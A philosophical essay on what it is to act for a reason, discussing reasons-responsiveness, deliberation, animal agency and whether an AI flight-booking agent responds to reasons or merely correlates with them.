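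Lord and Sylvan seem to want all three, or at least to remain neutral about reduction. They deny that responding to normative force requires representing it in any terms. They say that people's beliefs can be sensitive to whether one claim entails another, and that it is no more mysterious for a disposition to be sensitive to whether something is a good reason. Silverstein objects that views of this kind can't explain action for a bad reason, because a bad reason has no normative force for a disposition to be sensitive to.

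This objection is weaker against Lord and Sylvan than against some others, because they use rule-relative competence to deal with bad reasons. Sam follows a rule under which the car supports his conclusion, whether or not it really does. Silverstein could still ask why following a rule should count as responding to *apparent* force if nothing appears to Sam to be a reason. The answer seems to depend on whether following a rule is itself a way of finding something to be a reason, which is much the same question that divides Müller from Lord and Sylvan.

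### Why the match must be no accident

In the cases of the climber, the panicking man and the nurse, a consideration favours what happens and helps cause it, but it is partly luck that the two match. Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, holds that when someone responds to a reason, the connection between the reason and the action is not accidental. He distinguishes two ways of understanding this.

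On the usual view, the connection between a reason and an action is not an accident if the two would still have gone together had things been somewhat different. Heering calls this view *modalism* and thinks it has been so dominant that few people have asked whether it is right.

Suppose a third tenant leaves the building because of the fire, but a friend was about to phone and ask her to come down to the street, so she would have left at the same moment even without the fire. The fire is still the reason for which she left. A modalist can reply that we should ignore possibilities in which the friend phones, because a different process would then have led her outside. This seems fair, but we then have to identify the process that actually led her outside before we know which possibilities matter.

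A connection that holds across many possibilities can also be of the wrong kind. Lord and Sylvan discuss a case in which an angel makes someone believe that the cat is hungry whenever the cat's meowing is a good reason to believe it. The belief would never occur without the reason, yet the person has no competence of her own. They conclude that what someone would do in other cases is useful but fallible evidence of a competence.

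Heering proposes instead that two facts are connected non-accidentally when they have a *unified explanation*, one that can't be split into separate explanations of each. If two friends meet in a café because they arranged to, the arrangement explains why both are there. If one came in from the rain and the other to use the phone, we can explain each one's presence, but nothing further explains why they were there together. On this view, an action is a response to a reason when the reason provides a rational explanation of the action that can't be split in this way.

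Heering's proposal helps with the case of the climber. Letting go would make him safe because of facts about ropes and weights, but he let go because a thought upset him and loosened his grip. An equally upsetting thought about something else might have had the same effect, so it was a coincidence that this one was about the benefits of letting go. We still need to know which explanations are rational ones, but the proposal is more informative than the phrase "in the right way".

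### The same booking for different reasons

In variants B and D of the flight case, the AI agent avoids the cheapest flight and books the same alternative in both. Suppose that in D it has also read the file containing the visa rule, so its input is the same as in B. The variants then differ only in the dispositions training has produced in the system. The agent is led to avoid the flight by the visa rule in B and by an aversion to the airline in D.

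On Davidson's account, the agent doesn't act for a reason in either variant if it has no beliefs or desires. If it has them, then in B a desire to get the traveller to her destination and a belief that she needs a visa should cause the choice. We might describe the aversion in D as a desire too, and then the agent would act for a reason, but the reason wouldn't be that the traveller needs a visa.

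Changing the case slightly would normally bring out the difference:

| Change to the case | If the visa rule guides the choice | If the aversion guides it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller already has the visa | Books the flight | Avoids it |
| Another airline sells the cheapest flight, with the same layover | Avoids it | Books the flight |
| The disliked airline offers a cheaper direct flight | Books the direct flight | Avoids it |

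These results would be good evidence, but they could mislead us, as the friend's phone call and the angel could. The agent might have both the aversion and a competence with visa rules. If the aversion takes effect only when nothing else has ruled out a flight, the visa rule may guide the choice even though the agent would still avoid the flight if the traveller had the visa. Or a separate monitoring program might switch on the aversion to an airline whenever a traveller lacks a visa she needs, and switch it off otherwise. The agent would then pass every test in the table, although nothing in it would connect visas with the trip. We might say that the agent and the program *together* respond to the visa rule, but that is a claim about a different system.

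A version of the climber's problem could also arise for a machine. Suppose the visa rule appears in a badly formatted table that disrupts the model's output, so that the model leaves the cheapest flight off its list of options. The visa rule would then help cause the agent to avoid the flight. But a badly formatted table of baggage allowances would have had the same effect, while the visa rule written in plain prose would not.

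So we also have to look at what happens inside the system. For the agent to avoid the flight for the visa reason, the processing that leads to its choice must combine the rule with the facts that make it matter, such as the traveller's passport and her need to change planes. If an engineer blocked the influence of that information on the choice and left the rest alone, the agent in B should book the flight, unless it also has an aversion that would then make it avoid the flight. The agent in D should still avoid it. If the engineer instead blocked the influence of the airline's name, the agent in D should book the flight and the agent in B should still avoid it.

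The taking condition also requires the agent to represent the visa rule *as counting against* the flight, and this representation must help to produce the choice. One sign of this might be that many different drawbacks, such as a missing visa, a closed airport or a connection too short to make, all produce the same internal state, which counts against whichever option has them. This would be evidence but not proof, since the state might only record that an option is unlikely to be chosen. For Lord and Sylvan, separate routes from each drawback to the choice could be enough, provided that they amount to a competence. Lord and Sylvan do not define competence, so it is hard to say whether the effects of training are more like a skill or a brain lesion.

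On Heering's proposal, if the agent's aversion in D has nothing to do with visas, it is a coincidence that the flight it avoids is unsuitable. A foreign country's law explains why the flight is unsuitable, while the agent's training explains why it avoids the flight. In B, the fact that the traveller would be turned away explains both why the flight is unsuitable and, through the file, why the agent avoids it.

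But training can make the match less of a coincidence without making the visa rule the agent's reason. Suppose the agent acquired its aversion because bookings with this airline kept failing in training, and they failed because the airline's flights went through the country that requires the visa. The visa rule would then help to explain both why the flight is unsuitable and why the agent avoids it. Even so, it would be odd to say that the agent avoids today's flight *for* the reason that the traveller needs a visa. The rule shaped the aversion during training but has no influence on today's choice. If the traveller had the visa, and the file said so, the agent would still avoid the flight.

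## Sensitivity to reasons and its degrees

If an AI agent would avoid a flight whether or not the traveller had her visa, its choice isn't sensitive to the visa rule. But acting for a reason takes more than sensitivity. An old-fashioned thermostat is sensitive to temperature because it contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and starts the boiler. The cold explains why the heating comes on, and it may also be a reason for someone in the room to turn the heating on, but few people would say it is a reason for the thermostat to do anything.

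It is harder to say what the thermostat lacks. A digital thermostat stores the number 17 when its sensor measures 17 degrees, and the number can be wrong if the sensor is faulty. If this counts as representing the temperature, the thermostat must lack something else, because the cold still isn't a reason for it. The missing feature may be flexibility. Someone who is cold can close a window, find a jumper or ring the landlord, whereas the thermostat can only switch the boiler on or off.

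Learning may improve a response without turning it into something done for a reason. Some thermostats record when people usually get home and adjust the heating to suit them, but *two kinds of purposive action* groups learnt responses to stimuli with reflexes and contrasts both with purposive action.

The most promising suggestion is that the thermostat doesn't integrate the cold with other considerations. Someone who smells gas will leave the boiler off however cold she is, but the thermostat will start it anyway. Since reasons compete, a being that responds to them presumably has to let one consideration affect how much another counts. But an engineer could connect the thermostat to a gas detector, then to electricity prices, then to the family's calendar, and it isn't obvious when the cold would become a reason for it. We need a way to say how sensitive to reasons a being is, and how much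 sensitivity is enough.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The best-known account of such sensitivity comes from the debate about free will. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that people have the control needed for moral responsibility only if whatever produces their actions is responsive to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises.

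The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz so much that she wouldn't stop for $100. She needs money, though, and would stop for $1,000. If she heard that her mother had been seriously injured, she might keep dancing even though she thought she ought to go and help. She would then be receptive to that reason but not reactive to it.

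Someone is *strongly* responsive if she would recognise and act on any sufficient reason she had to do something else. Moral responsibility can't require this, because everyone who knowingly does wrong would then be excused. Someone is *weakly* responsive if she would recognise and act on such a reason in at least one possible situation. This is not enough for moral responsibility. If Matilda would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, she would be weakly responsive, but we would doubt her sanity.

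Fischer and Ravizza therefore propose *moderate* responsiveness, which requires more receptivity than reactivity. The person must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that would make sense to an observer who understood her values and beliefs. But she need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

An agent who responds to several reasons instead of one may still not respond in a sensible pattern. McKenna imagines Edwina, for example, who would refuse to help Edward only if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

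### Ten bookings

Suppose an AI agent normally books the cheapest flight, but in each of ten cases there is a sufficient reason to book a different one. In three cases the airline would turn the traveller away, in others the connection is too short, and in one the cheap fare is only for bereaved relatives, so booking it would mean lying. Before each booking, the agent lists the flight's drawbacks. Suppose also that this list shows exactly which reasons the agent recognises.

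Three agents might do as follows:

| Agent | Reasons recognised | Reasons acted on | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 10 | Strong |
| Thrifty | 9, in an intelligible pattern | 3 | Moderate |
| Erratic | 1 | 1 | Weak |

The thorough agent changes its booking every time. Strong responsiveness covers every possible situation, so ten successes are only evidence of it.

The thrifty agent misses one reason, a rule published in Icelandic, because it handles Icelandic badly. It lists the other nine, including the need to lie, but still books the cheapest flight unless the airline would turn the traveller away. It is moderately responsive because it recognises reasons in an understandable pattern and acts on at least one of them.

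The erratic agent lists a 35-minute connection as too short and books another flight, but it doesn't list a 30-minute connection or any of the other drawbacks. It is therefore only weakly responsive. If it had also ignored the 35-minute connection, these ten cases would give us no evidence of even weak responsiveness.

The thrifty agent would still be moderately responsive if it had acted on one reason instead of three. Fischer and Ravizza hold that reacting to a single reason shows a general capacity to react to any reason one recognises. This is hard to believe of the thrifty agent, which acted on the three strongest reasons and so may be able to react only to very strong ones.

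The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related oddity in the account. If a wrongdoer's actions are causally determined, she would ignore the same reason again in identical circumstances. So the evidence that she could have acted on it has to come from her reactions to *other* reasons. Likewise, if the thrifty agent always produces the same output for the same input, rerunning it on one of the six bookings where it recognised a reason and ignored it won't show that it could have acted on that reason.

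Alfred Mele raises a similar problem with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years. Fred would leave if the house were on fire, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account he is responsive enough to be responsible for staying in. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) is willing to strengthen the requirement so that reacting only in extreme situations would not be enough, though he doesn't say exactly where to draw the line. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza think.

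An alternative is to treat responsiveness as a matter of degree even above the minimum. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) compare two people who each break a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Marcia is depressed and can hardly get off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a favourite film. Both would go out for a million dollars or to escape a fire. But Thomas would also have gone if something slightly worse had been on television, whereas only something dramatic would have moved Marcia. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas is more reactive, and so more to blame, because much less would have had to be different for him to act on a sufficient reason.

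This gives us something to measure besides the number of successes. Suppose two agents each recognise nine reasons and act on three. The first might have acted on the remaining six if the traveller had merely written "please check for problems", while the second might have booked the cheapest flight whatever she wrote.

### Which process has to be responsive?

Fischer and Ravizza attribute responsiveness to the *mechanism*, or process, that actually produces an action, rather than to the whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example about Frank Zappa. Frank is playing the banjo because he wants to, but unknown to him, a demon called Jerry Garcia will make him go on playing if he shows any sign of stopping. Jerry never has to interfere, so Frank seems to play freely. But if Jimi Hendrix asked Frank to play the guitar instead, Jerry would make him keep playing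 the banjo. Frank, with Jerry standing by, therefore isn't responsive to Hendrix's request, but the ordinary process of thinking that led him to play is, because without Jerry it would lead him to switch to the guitar when Hendrix asked.

The difficulty is that we have to know what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and can resist it only when a very strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They say a different mechanism operates in those cases. McKenna objects that we could just as well say the same mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. If so, a single reaction doesn't show a general capacity, and the choice between these descriptions looks arbitrary.

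Ishtiyaque Haji offers a more definite rule. When we imagine other situations, we should hold fixed the person's scheme of values and the desire that led to the action, including the source of that desire's strength. A severe addict's desire for the drug would then react to only a few reasons, such as the fear of immediate death. Fischer and Ravizza could accept this rule as an improvement to their account, but it is of little use for a system whose desires are in dispute.

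Carl Ginet suggests dropping mechanisms and asking what the person, *as she actually was*, would have done given other reasons. Fischer likes the suggestion but suspects that it faces the same problem, because we would have to decide which features belong to the person as she actually was.

For an AI agent, we could at least state what we are holding fixed. We might keep the model's connection strengths and instructions the same and vary only the facts about the flight. If a separate program deletes unsuitable flights before the model receives the list, we can test the model with and without it. The model may respond badly to visa rules on its own but well in combination with the program. These tests don't settle whether the mechanism is the model alone or the model with the program, but we may not need to know. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on the bookings should test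 the two together, and it should remove the program if it wants to know whether the model itself responds to visa rules.

Fischer and Ravizza also require that a responsive mechanism be the person's own, because someone might have had one implanted in her. On their view, a person makes a mechanism her own, normally while growing up, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and accepting that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also base this view of herself on her evidence.

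Mele objects to the second requirement with the example of Phil, an otherwise normal man whom a philosopher has persuaded that nobody is a fair target for such attitudes. It would be odd if Phil could escape responsibility just by believing this. Fischer says he might drop this requirement and keep the other two.

### From responsibility to having reasons

Fischer and Ravizza offer this as a condition of moral responsibility. Having reasons seems to require less. In another of Mele's examples, brainwashers change Beth's values overnight, making her almost a psychological duplicate of Ann. If the love of hard work she now shares with Ann leads Beth to stay late at the office to finish a report, she may not be responsible for staying, because the values weren't her own. But she surely stays for a reason, and can tell us what it is. So acting for a reason doesn't seem to require owning the mechanism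 in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

Having reasons for action does not seem to require recognising moral reasons. Someone who recognised no moral reasons could still take an umbrella because it was raining. People can also have reasons they are unlikely to act on. If Fred's oldest friend is waiting outside, Fred has a reason to go out, and he may be painfully aware of it even though only a fire would make him leave.

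The demand for an intelligible pattern of recognition is more useful. The erratic agent gets the right answer about a 35-minute connection but flags no problem with a 30-minute one, so it doesn't seem to have the competence to use a short connection as the reason it is. Like Lois, who knew her fish contained salmonella but thought it harmless, the erratic agent can have access to the fact without possessing it as a reason.

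But we can't use the grades to determine whether a system recognises reasons at all, because we have to decide what counts as recognition before assigning them. If recognising a reason just means being in some internal state that varies with the relevant facts, a thermostat connected to enough sensors could be highly receptive. If it means seeing that the facts count in favour of something, some philosophers would deny that even a dog can do it. People who disagree about whether language models are responsive to reasons may be using different standards for recognition.

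### Could a lookup table do the same?

Suppose an engineer replaces the thorough agent with a table. Each row fully describes a possible situation and gives the drawbacks the thorough agent would list and the booking it would make. A simple program finds the matching row and copies out the answer. The table produces the same pattern of responses as the thorough agent, but it doesn't seem to be responding to reasons. The same objection comes up in debates about whether a machine that behaves intelligently must be intelligent.

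One reply is that such tables become impossible to build as the number of relevant facts grows. If twenty yes-or-no facts matter to a booking, the table needs 2<sup>20</sup> rows, just over a million. If a hundred facts matter, it needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than any computer could store. So when a system copes well with a very wide range of situations, we can be confident that it isn't using such a table. But this only makes the pattern good evidence of responsiveness. A table with a million rows is also still possible to build.

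Fischer and Ravizza could reply that they never meant the pattern to be enough. What someone would do in other situations matters as evidence about the process that produced her actual choice. But it isn't clear what this process is in the table's case. If it is the search through the whole table, it would produce a different booking whenever the situation called for one, so it seems to be strongly responsive. If it is the single row that supplied the answer, it isn't responsive at all, because that row always gives the same booking. The objection about identifying mechanisms therefore makes this one harder to answer.

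Heering argues that we should look at whether the reason explains, in the right way, what a person actually does, rather than at the pattern. People can have "rational blind spots", very local flaws that would interfere in the situations we want to use as a test. Someone might respond to a reason perfectly well today even though a blind spot would have stopped her if things had been slightly different.

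This approach gives a more satisfying account of the table. The engineer copied an answer from the thorough agent, which avoided the flight because the traveller lacked a visa. So the visa rule helps to explain the table's booking, but any response to the rule occurred before the table existed. If a random process had happened to fill in every row correctly, the visa rule wouldn't explain the booking.

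A learning system also gets its dispositions from earlier events, in its case training. We can distinguish it from a table by checking whether it handles the same consideration in the same way across different cases. Suppose airlines stop turning away people without a visa. If the lack of a visa is one of the twenty facts in the table, it appears in half of the rows, and the engineer has to check each of those 524,288 rows. In a system that combines considerations when it makes a choice, a single change to how it handles visas should alter every booking that depended on them and leave the rest unchanged.

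A short program that adds a penalty to the fare for each drawback would also pass this test. Unlike the table, it weighs the visa against the price each time it makes a booking. Anyone who denies that it acts for reasons has to name a further condition that it doesn't meet.

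## Whether having reasons requires deliberation

Some philosophers would say that only a being that can deliberate has reasons, where deliberating means considering what speaks for and against your options in order to settle what to do. On this view, the program that adds a penalty to the fare for each of a flight's drawbacks has no reasons. It never considers whether it is worth paying more to avoid a flight for which the traveler lacks a visa. An engineer decided that, and the program can't reconsider her decision if she was wrong.

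### Stepping back from an inclination

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, reaches this view by comparing people with other animals. On the account of action she takes from Kant, an *incentive* makes it occur to an agent to act, and a *principle* determines what the agent does in response. For a cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a mouse's movements are an incentive. Korsgaard calls an animal's principles its instincts, but they needn't be inborn. A puppy that has met a porcupine, for example, will see porcupines as things to avoid. She calls this ability to learn *intelligence*, which she distinguishes from rationality.

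A cat is aware of a mouse as something to chase. A person who feels like chasing something is also aware that she wants to, and that this desire is why she is inclined to run, so she can ask whether she should. The strength of her desire can't answer that question, because she is asking whether to act on the desire, so she needs a reason. The cat can't ask the question, so it doesn't need a reason.

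Korsgaard also argues from an example of Thomas Nagel's, retold in McAninch's *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* (2014). A man has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and his belief that there is a pencil sharpener in front of him cause his action, but they don't make sense of it. If he had been conditioned to use vending machines instead, he would get his drink, but Korsgaard says that being conditioned to do the correct thing doesn't make anyone more rational. In her view, he must see for himself how the coin is connected with the drink, and be motivated by seeing it. The fare program seems to be in the same position as the man at the vending machine.

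Reflection also seems to explain why we hold people to account. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) describes "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that you ought to do it. She believes non-rational animals don't have it. We can ask a colleague to justify what she did, and expect her to do better next time if she can't. Steward (2022) points out in *Animal Agency* that we can't demand justifications or excuses from animals.

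### Three demands

The claim that having reasons requires deliberation could mean several things:

- *Deliberating each time:* you act for a reason only if you have deliberated first.
- *Being able to deliberate:* you have reasons, and can act for them, only if you are able to step back and ask what to do, whether or not you do so on this occasion.
- *Having the concept of a reason:* you have reasons, and can act for them, only if you can think of a consideration as counting in favour of something.

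A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road hasn't deliberated, but she can deliberate and she has the concept of a reason. Someone may also be able to deliberate without the concept. A person choosing a route home could weigh the traffic against the distance and never think of either as a *reason*, though she would need the concept to ask Korsgaard's question. Requiring an agent to have the concept is a weaker demand than the taking condition, because she doesn't have to apply the concept whenever she acts.

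Korsgaard's comparison of the cat with the person supports requiring the ability to deliberate, but it doesn't imply that people deliberate before everything they do. It is hard to say who has this ability, though. Korsgaard counts infants and people with severe dementia as rational beings whose reason is undeveloped or no longer working. If that is right, "able" no longer describes what someone can do now. An infant could meet the requirement although she can't yet deliberate about anything, and a dog that can do just as much might fail it.

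### The regress

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (who is not the Mark Schroeder of the Factoring Account) argue that acting for a reason can't always depend on deliberation:

1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity, and people do it for reasons.
2. Suppose that nobody can do anything for a reason without deliberating first.
3. Then nobody can deliberate without first deliberating about whether to deliberate, and that would take still earlier deliberation.
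4. So nobody could ever begin.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary. On their view, deliberation is a tool that helps people respond well in difficult situations. Suppose a woman sits down on Sunday to compare two job offers because she has to reply on Monday. If she needed to deliberate before she could act on that reason, she would have had to deliberate earlier about whether to spend Sunday comparing jobs. She would have needed a reason for that earlier deliberation too, and acting on it would have required still more deliberation beforehand.

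Arpaly and Schroeder develop their view in *In Praise of Desire*. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this argument "somewhat inconclusive" and thinks opponents have several defences. For example, they might deny the first premise. The woman could find herself in the shower comparing the jobs, without having any reason to start. The series would then end with deliberation that she didn't undertake for a reason.

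This defence doesn't save the claim that every act done for a reason requires deliberation, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. Some deliberation may start by itself, but the woman who sits down on Sunday does so because of the deadline, and she needn't have deliberated about whether to sit down. Ordinary actions such as cooking also count against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a view that Candace Vogler develops from Elizabeth Anscombe, on which an action's rationality doesn't depend on the thinking that led up to it. A cook who is asked why she is chopping nuts can truthfully answer that she is making a salad, because chopping them is a step towards the salad whether or not she thought about it beforehand.

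The other two demands survive, because you can have an ability without exercising it before you act, and having a concept isn't an act. The woman is able to step back from her decision to sit down as well as from her choice between the jobs. Arpaly and Schroeder think that the regress also arises for theories that appeal to merely *possible* deliberation. They are right about a theory on which your act is done for a reason *because* you could have reached it by deliberating. That possible deliberation would itself have been done for reasons, which we would have to explain by further possible deliberation, without end. But someone could say only that beings who can't deliberate don't act for reasons, and explain in some other way how the rest of us do. This position faces no regress, though its defender still needs to explain what the ability to deliberate contributes.

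### Recognition without deliberation

Korsgaard's argument about the pencil sharpener requires an agent to recognize her reason each time she acts, even if she doesn't deliberate. McAninch argues that this also leads to a regress. For example, someone might want more satisfying work and believe that a new job would provide it. If the desire and belief simply cause her to look for one, Korsgaard will say that she might as well have been conditioned to look. So she must also judge that they give her a reason to look, and be moved by this judgement. But Peter Railton points out that the judgement could also just happen to her. If she needs a second judgement to make the first her own, she will need a third to make the second her own, and so on.

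Korsgaard replies that some principles guide us simply because we are acting. One is the principle of taking the means to your ends, which is involved in acting roughly as propelling yourself through water is involved in swimming. Someone who splashes about and gets nowhere is still trying to swim, so we can criticise her swimming. Similarly, someone trying to take the means to her ends is already following the principle, even if badly, and needs no further reason to follow it.

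McAninch asks whether following such a principle also requires recognising that it gives you a reason. If it does, the regress continues. If it doesn't, people can be active, and not merely conditioned, without recognising anything as a reason, and it is hard to see why acting for a reason should require recognition. Korsgaard could insist that reasons and principles differ in this respect. But she introduced recognition to rule out people who do the right thing by luck, and someone's habit of judging the right things to be reasons could also be a result of luck.

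This seems a serious problem for Korsgaard, and we can explain what is wrong with the man at the pencil sharpener without her requirement. He would keep putting coins in it however many times it failed to give him a drink. An ordinary thirsty person who sees that a vending machine is out of order looks for a tap instead. She is sensitive to the connection between inserting a coin and getting a drink, and this sensitivity doesn't require her to think about reasons.

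McAninch doesn't make the ability to deliberate a condition of having reasons, but still thinks reflection matters because it makes people *answerable* for what they do. Robert keeps putting off his annual visit to the doctor. He says he is too busy, but he is really afraid of hearing that he has cancer. When his spouse points this out, he realises that it is true and that it isn't a good reason, and he calls the doctor. Frank avoids the doctor out of the same fear and also admits that it is a bad reason, but he can't make himself go. On McAninch's view, both men acted for a reason before anyone confronted them, but only Robert is answerable, because rejecting his reason changes what he does.

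### Huckleberry Finn

Robert would have denied having his reason, whereas Huckleberry Finn would deny that his is a reason, or at least a good enough one. Huck believes he is morally obliged to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't do it when he gets the chance, and he sees this as a weakness in himself. Borchert and Dewey's *In Praise of Animals* explains the case with Arpaly's distinction between being moved by the thought that an action is right and being moved by the features that make it right. Huck doesn't think he is doing the right thing, but he is moved by Jim's humanity and their friendship.

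You could object that Huck isn't responding to anything. Perhaps squeamishness overcame him, much as panic overcame the man who sprinted from the fire alarm. This is hard to rule out from a single failure to act. Another of Arpaly's examples is harder to explain this way. A student waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates with their work. Helping someone well means noticing what she hasn't understood and trying another explanation, which a fit of weakness wouldn't lead him to do. His classmates' needs seem to guide what he does, although his own theory implies he should ignore them.

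Huck's exact motive affects whether he deserves praise. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Arpaly and Schroeder praise him on the assumption that he wants everyone to be treated with respect. If he just wanted never to turn in a friend, they wouldn't praise him, because he would also protect a friend who was about to do something dreadful. But either way he acts on a consideration, whether that Jim is a person or that Jim is his friend.

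Huck can deliberate and has the concept of a reason, so he isn't a counterexample to either demand. But his case makes the demand for an ability to deliberate harder to motivate, because he used that ability, reached the wrong answer, and responded to the reason anyway. A defender might say that Huck could never have come to care about Jim as he does without years of talking and thinking about how people treat each other. That is plausible for something as complex as respect for persons, but less so for simple considerations, such as that someone is in pain.

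### Do animals act for reasons?

Hans-Johann Glock argues that many animals act in the light of facts. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) describes Glock's two conditions for action. First, the animal must be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as a dog can once it has learnt not to attack strangers. Second, its information about the world must be separate from what it wants. Leopard frogs supposedly fail this condition because they snap at any black spot they see, even when it isn't a fly or they aren't hungry. Pigs meet it, since they look for mud only when they want to bathe. Glock adds that reasons are facts, and that an animal can be aware of a fact by perceiving its surroundings, without knowing anything about its own mind. On this view, a pig that heads for the mud acts in the light of a reason.

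The last step needs more argument. Many facts aren't reasons to do anything in particular, and an animal might register a fact without registering what action it favours. Glock's opponents think that to act in the light of a reason, you must be able to reflect on it as a reason. That requires the concept of a reason, which they think requires language.

Glock agrees that reflecting on reasons takes some command of language, but denies that acting for reasons takes reflection. He argues that nobody could develop the capacity to reflect on her reasons if she didn't have any. This shows that reflection can't come first, but a child might begin to act for reasons and to reflect on them at the same time, as she learns to answer "why?" with "because". Still, when a baby who can't yet talk crawls around a chair to reach a ball, it is natural to say that she goes around the chair because it is in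 the way.

Niederl thinks Glock concedes too much, and that on Glock's own account of concepts an animal could have the concept of a reason without language. The evidence includes research suggesting that animals attribute intentions to others. If Niederl is right, some animals would meet even the requirement of having the concept of a reason. But an animal could realise that another animal is after the food without thinking that anything counts in favour of going after it.

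Korsgaard is willing to say that an animal takes one thing to count in favour of another. The smell of a pie can make you salivate or go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. She says the difference must be that you grasp going to the kitchen as a somehow appropriate response. She thinks the same difference exists in animals, although she admits that it is hard to say what it consists in. On her view, however, an animal can't know the ground of its action *as* a ground. A cat that comes to the kitchen because it smells fish acts on a ground, but it can't ask whether the smell is a good enough ground for coming.

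If the cat takes the smell to count in favour of coming, and comes because of it, the smell is very close to being its motivating reason. Korsgaard reserves the word "reason" for what a reflective being still endorses after questioning it. The distinction is real, because only a reflective being can discover that it has been acting on bad grounds. But this ability concerns what a being can do about its responses, and lacking it doesn't show that a being isn't responding to anything. Steward suspects that the two sides are partly using "rationality" in different senses. Some mean a set of powers that come in degrees, while others mean a whole way of life transformed by the ability to respond to reasons as such.

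### A cat in a burning building

Borchert and Dewey appeal to praise to argue that animals can act for reasons. A cat called Scarlett reportedly went into a burning building to save her five kittens. Firefighters found her checking on the kittens, though her eyelids were burnt and she couldn't see them. Borchert and Dewey compare her with a human mother, Angel, who ran back into her burning house for her third child. On accounts like Arpaly's, someone deserves praise for a right action if the reasons why she did it are the reasons that make it right. Saving the kittens was right partly because they would otherwise have suffered, and this seems to be part of why Scarlett did it. So such accounts imply that she deserves some praise.

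Arpaly herself thinks that dogs can't respond to moral reasons, because they can't grasp or even track things like friendship or respect for persons. Borchert and Dewey answer that animals can certainly track pain. They add that the more sophisticated the concepts we require, the fewer people like Huck will meet the requirement, and his case was the reason for adopting this kind of account.

Arpaly could reply by using what she and Schroeder say about Huck's motive. They don't require him to think that his action is right, but they do require him to want the right thing, conceived in the right way. Scarlett might want only that *her* kittens be safe, just as Huck might want only to protect his friends. Their condition would then exclude Scarlett without requiring anyone to reflect. But it might also exclude Angel, if she was moved only by love for her own child, and few people would accept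 excluding her.

Mark Rowlands and some other philosophers say that animals act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for what they do. In Rowlands's account, a dog that drags an injured dog off a busy road is moved by an emotion that is sensitive to the other's distress, even if it can't form the thought that distress is bad. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, argues that this position is unstable if responsibility depends on the quality of someone's will, as one prominent theory holds. On that theory, making it easier to have moral motives also makes it easier to be responsible. Delon warns that this could harm animals, because people who see predators as immoral might treat them worse.

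We don't have to settle any of this to claim that Scarlett went in *because* her kittens were in danger. The evidence matters more for that claim. Nobody saw her go in, and Borchert and Dewey use her story as an illustration, not as proof. They reject the explanation that she acted on mere instinct, since psychologists have used that word for stereotyped movements and a rescue from a fire is not stereotyped. But a general urge to carry kittens away from heat could still explain much of what she did. To rule it out, we would want to know whether she would have left a kitten that was already safe, or found another way in if the door had been blocked.

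### When weighing pros and cons is deliberation

Scarlett seems to respond to a reason without deliberating. An AI agent might do the opposite, and seem to deliberate without responding to a reason. Before it books a flight, it writes that the cheapest fare saves £90, but that the layover requires a transit visa, which the traveller doesn't have, and that a refused passenger loses the whole fare. It concludes that the more expensive flight is better. A careful human travel agent could have written the same paragraph, but it is an open question whether the AI agent deliberates by writing it.

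One function of deliberation is to settle what to do. A summary of *In praise of desire* by CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, describes reason as the ability to perform mental actions that help us become settled about what to think or do. Someone who has already accepted a job may go through the pros and cons with a friend, but she is no longer deliberating about whether to take it. Similarly, suppose an artificial agent writes a paragraph of reasoning and then books the more expensive flight. If it would have booked that flight whatever it had written, the paragraph is only a commentary on the booking. We could test this by changing the paragraph's conclusion before the agent books and seeing whether the booking changes. Experiments are needed to establish whether the reasoning that language models write out determines what they do.

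The considerations must bear on the right question as well as settle the matter, since even a coin toss could settle it. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) compares predicting that you will lose a game with deciding to lose it. You predict it from evidence, such as your opponent's skill, but you decide to lose because of something you think counts in favour of losing, perhaps that your opponent is a child who needs encouragement. Similarly, "Travel agents usually avoid this layover" is evidence about what a travel agent will book, while "She would be turned away at the airport" bears on what to book. But a system could produce the second sentence merely because a travel agent would be likely to write it next, so we can't tell from the wording which question the process addresses.

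Deliberation also has to follow the relations of support between considerations. Korsgaard points out that you could believe two premises and the conclusion that follows from them without noticing the connection. Similarly, a paragraph can list sound premises and a sound conclusion even if nothing in the process that produced it led from one to the other. If we insert a line saying that the traveller obtained a visa last week, the rest of the paragraph should change more than if we insert a line about the colour of the aircraft. The steps don't have to be correct, since people often deliberate badly. But like the splashing swimmer, a bad deliberator is at least trying to get it right, and one sign of this is that she revises her conclusion when someone shows her the mistake.

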